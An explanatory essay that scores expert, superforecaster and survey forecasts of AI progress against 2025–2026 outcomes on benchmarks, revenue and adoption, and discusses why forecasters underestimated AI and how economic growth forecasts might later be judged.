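In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, with 339 experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The organisers plan to send the panel new questions about once a month through 2028. Sarma and colleagues think that questioning the same people repeatedly may help to separate real changes of mind from noise, but there has been little time for this yet. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes the first round in which the panel repeated one of its 2025 questions.

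The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and later scored its early forecasts, along with others, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Revenue here is annualised, meaning what the companies would earn in a year at their current rate.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
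| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of coding | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time (METR) | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

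Todd's forecasts were higher than most, so the typical forecaster did even worse on the two tests. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were usually slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected in six months took six to 18. The scenario *AI 2027* was among the most accurate, since events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as it described. But it forecast that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

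Maths was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems with a $1 million prize) was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the LEAP experts were more optimistic, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd, who thinks AI seems to have solved it, had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

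Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on output or employment by now. This success is less informative than the errors, because forecasters who expected fast AI progress mostly made the same prediction about the economy as those who expected slow progress, so we can't use it to judge whose reasoning was better.

Some of Todd's higher forecasts may also turn out wrong. Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 now looks too high. Todd thinks a forecast that AI will help with 12% of work tasks by 2027 could still be on track. But Harvard's tracker found that workers used AI for 5.3% of their hours in August 2026. If the 5.7% in the table measures the same thing, that share has not grown since the end of 2025.

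Epoch AI scored a separate survey in which 421 people made forecasts for 2025. Most had some experience of AI but were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts of AI's abilities were much more accurate than those in Todd's table.

| Measure | Before the forecast | Median forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
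| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were close on most of the tests but expected about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate about the next year than the rest.

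The group was also far from typical. People who follow AI closely enough to answer a long survey about it may know its trends better than most experts do, which would help them more on the tests than on questions about customers and voters.

### Did history cause the errors?

The superforecasters' errors may not come from relying on history. Superforecasters often start from base rates, but most of the reasons that forecasters have published are about AI.

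In the 2022 tournament, teams that argued for a late arrival of advanced AI said that *scaling laws*, the regular improvement of models as developers add computing power and data, might stop holding, and that AI would then need new breakthroughs. They also argued that people impressed by recent progress were neglecting the longer view, which is closer to an argument from history. Hadshar's summary combines the teams' arguments, so it doesn't show how much the superforecasters relied on each one.

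Todd's more specific explanation is that AI had improved faster since 2024 than before, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a forecast about halfway between the two trends, but the faster one continued. This was partial pooling, using AI's own earlier record instead of the records of other technologies. The method was reasonable but gave too much weight to the older data.

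Todd also did not fully appreciate that early test scores tend to keep doubling rather than rise by the same number of points each time. A score that starts at 2% and reaches 4% six months later will be at 10% after two years if it keeps gaining 2 points every six months, but at 32% if it keeps doubling. Todd forecast more accurately after correcting this and the other mistake.

Todd had expected a larger gap in maths between AI solving hard problems with known answers and AI having new ideas. This distinction was reasonable to test, and it implied that high scores on FrontierMath would come well before original results, but that did not happen.

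Epoch AI found similar mistakes in the survey about 2025. People who underestimated Cybench scores often cited the test's difficulty without working out how fast scores were already rising. On revenue, many assumed that it would keep doubling or tripling each year. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

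Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that economists look at what AI can already do and assume that future AI will do the same things better. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over by assuming that a programmer would have to write the rules for each task. Modern language models learn many tasks that nobody could write rules for. A 2016 Harvard Business Review list of AI's abilities left out programming, maths and answering questions, which became some of its most important uses.

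Erdil argues that Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's effect on productivity has the same weakness. About 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, are exposed to language models, and companies would find about 23% of those worth automating, or 4.6% of all tasks. Automation would cut the cost of these tasks by about 15%, making them about 18% more productive (1/0.85 − 1). Multiplying 4.6% by 18% gives a productivity gain of about 0.8% over ten years, close to Acemoglu's figure.

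Nearly all of these inputs describe AI as it was at the time. If AI became able to do half of all tasks and half of those were worth automating, the same calculation would give 4.4%. The estimate is low mainly because it assumes that AI will not learn many new kinds of work, which is a claim about AI rather than history. But the ten years it covers are not over, so Erdil's criticism gives a reason to doubt the estimate but does not show that it has failed.

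Erdil prefers to start from the human brain when forecasting tasks that AI can't do yet, because the brain shows how much computing is enough. For tasks that AI already does passably, Erdil thinks extending trends works better. That fits the results in Epoch AI's survey, where the tests had existing scores to extend. The evidence for starting from the brain is weaker. Erdil cites Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in 1999 that human-level AI would arrive in 2029, but that date hasn't come. Hans Moravec used the same approach and predicted 2010, which was too early.

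The published reasons suggest that people underestimated AI's abilities more often because they distrusted or misread AI's own trends than because they relied too much on electricity or steam engines. That caution may still come from experience in other fields. Someone who has seen many rapid trends slow down will expect this one to slow too, even if they never mention another field. Clancy's lifetime of evidence could have this effect and leave little trace in a written rationale.

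### Growth forecasts are not yet due

Historical evidence plays a larger part in forecasts of economic growth. Moll and Imas doubt that growth will reach double digits in the next 10 to 15 years. They quote Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who advises people to plan for the economy to double during the 2030s, possibly more than once. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100% a year. It is much too early to score either prediction.

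The ordinary growth of the past four years is very weak evidence about which group in the 2022 tournament forecast better. The experts gave a 25% chance of growth above 15% by 2100. If that chance is spread evenly over the years, it implies a 98.5% chance of no such growth from 2023 to 2026. The same calculation gives 99.9% for the superforecasters. This evidence therefore favours the superforecasters by only about 1.01 to 1, and by even less if the experts expected fast growth to come late in the century.

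Todd's scoring covers only 18 months and Epoch AI's covers only one year, both during a period of unusually fast progress. The surveys also overlap, since both include FrontierMath and the revenue of the same companies. A slowdown in AI could make the cautious forecasters look much better within a few years.

More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five AI experts who answered gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought that outcome very likely.
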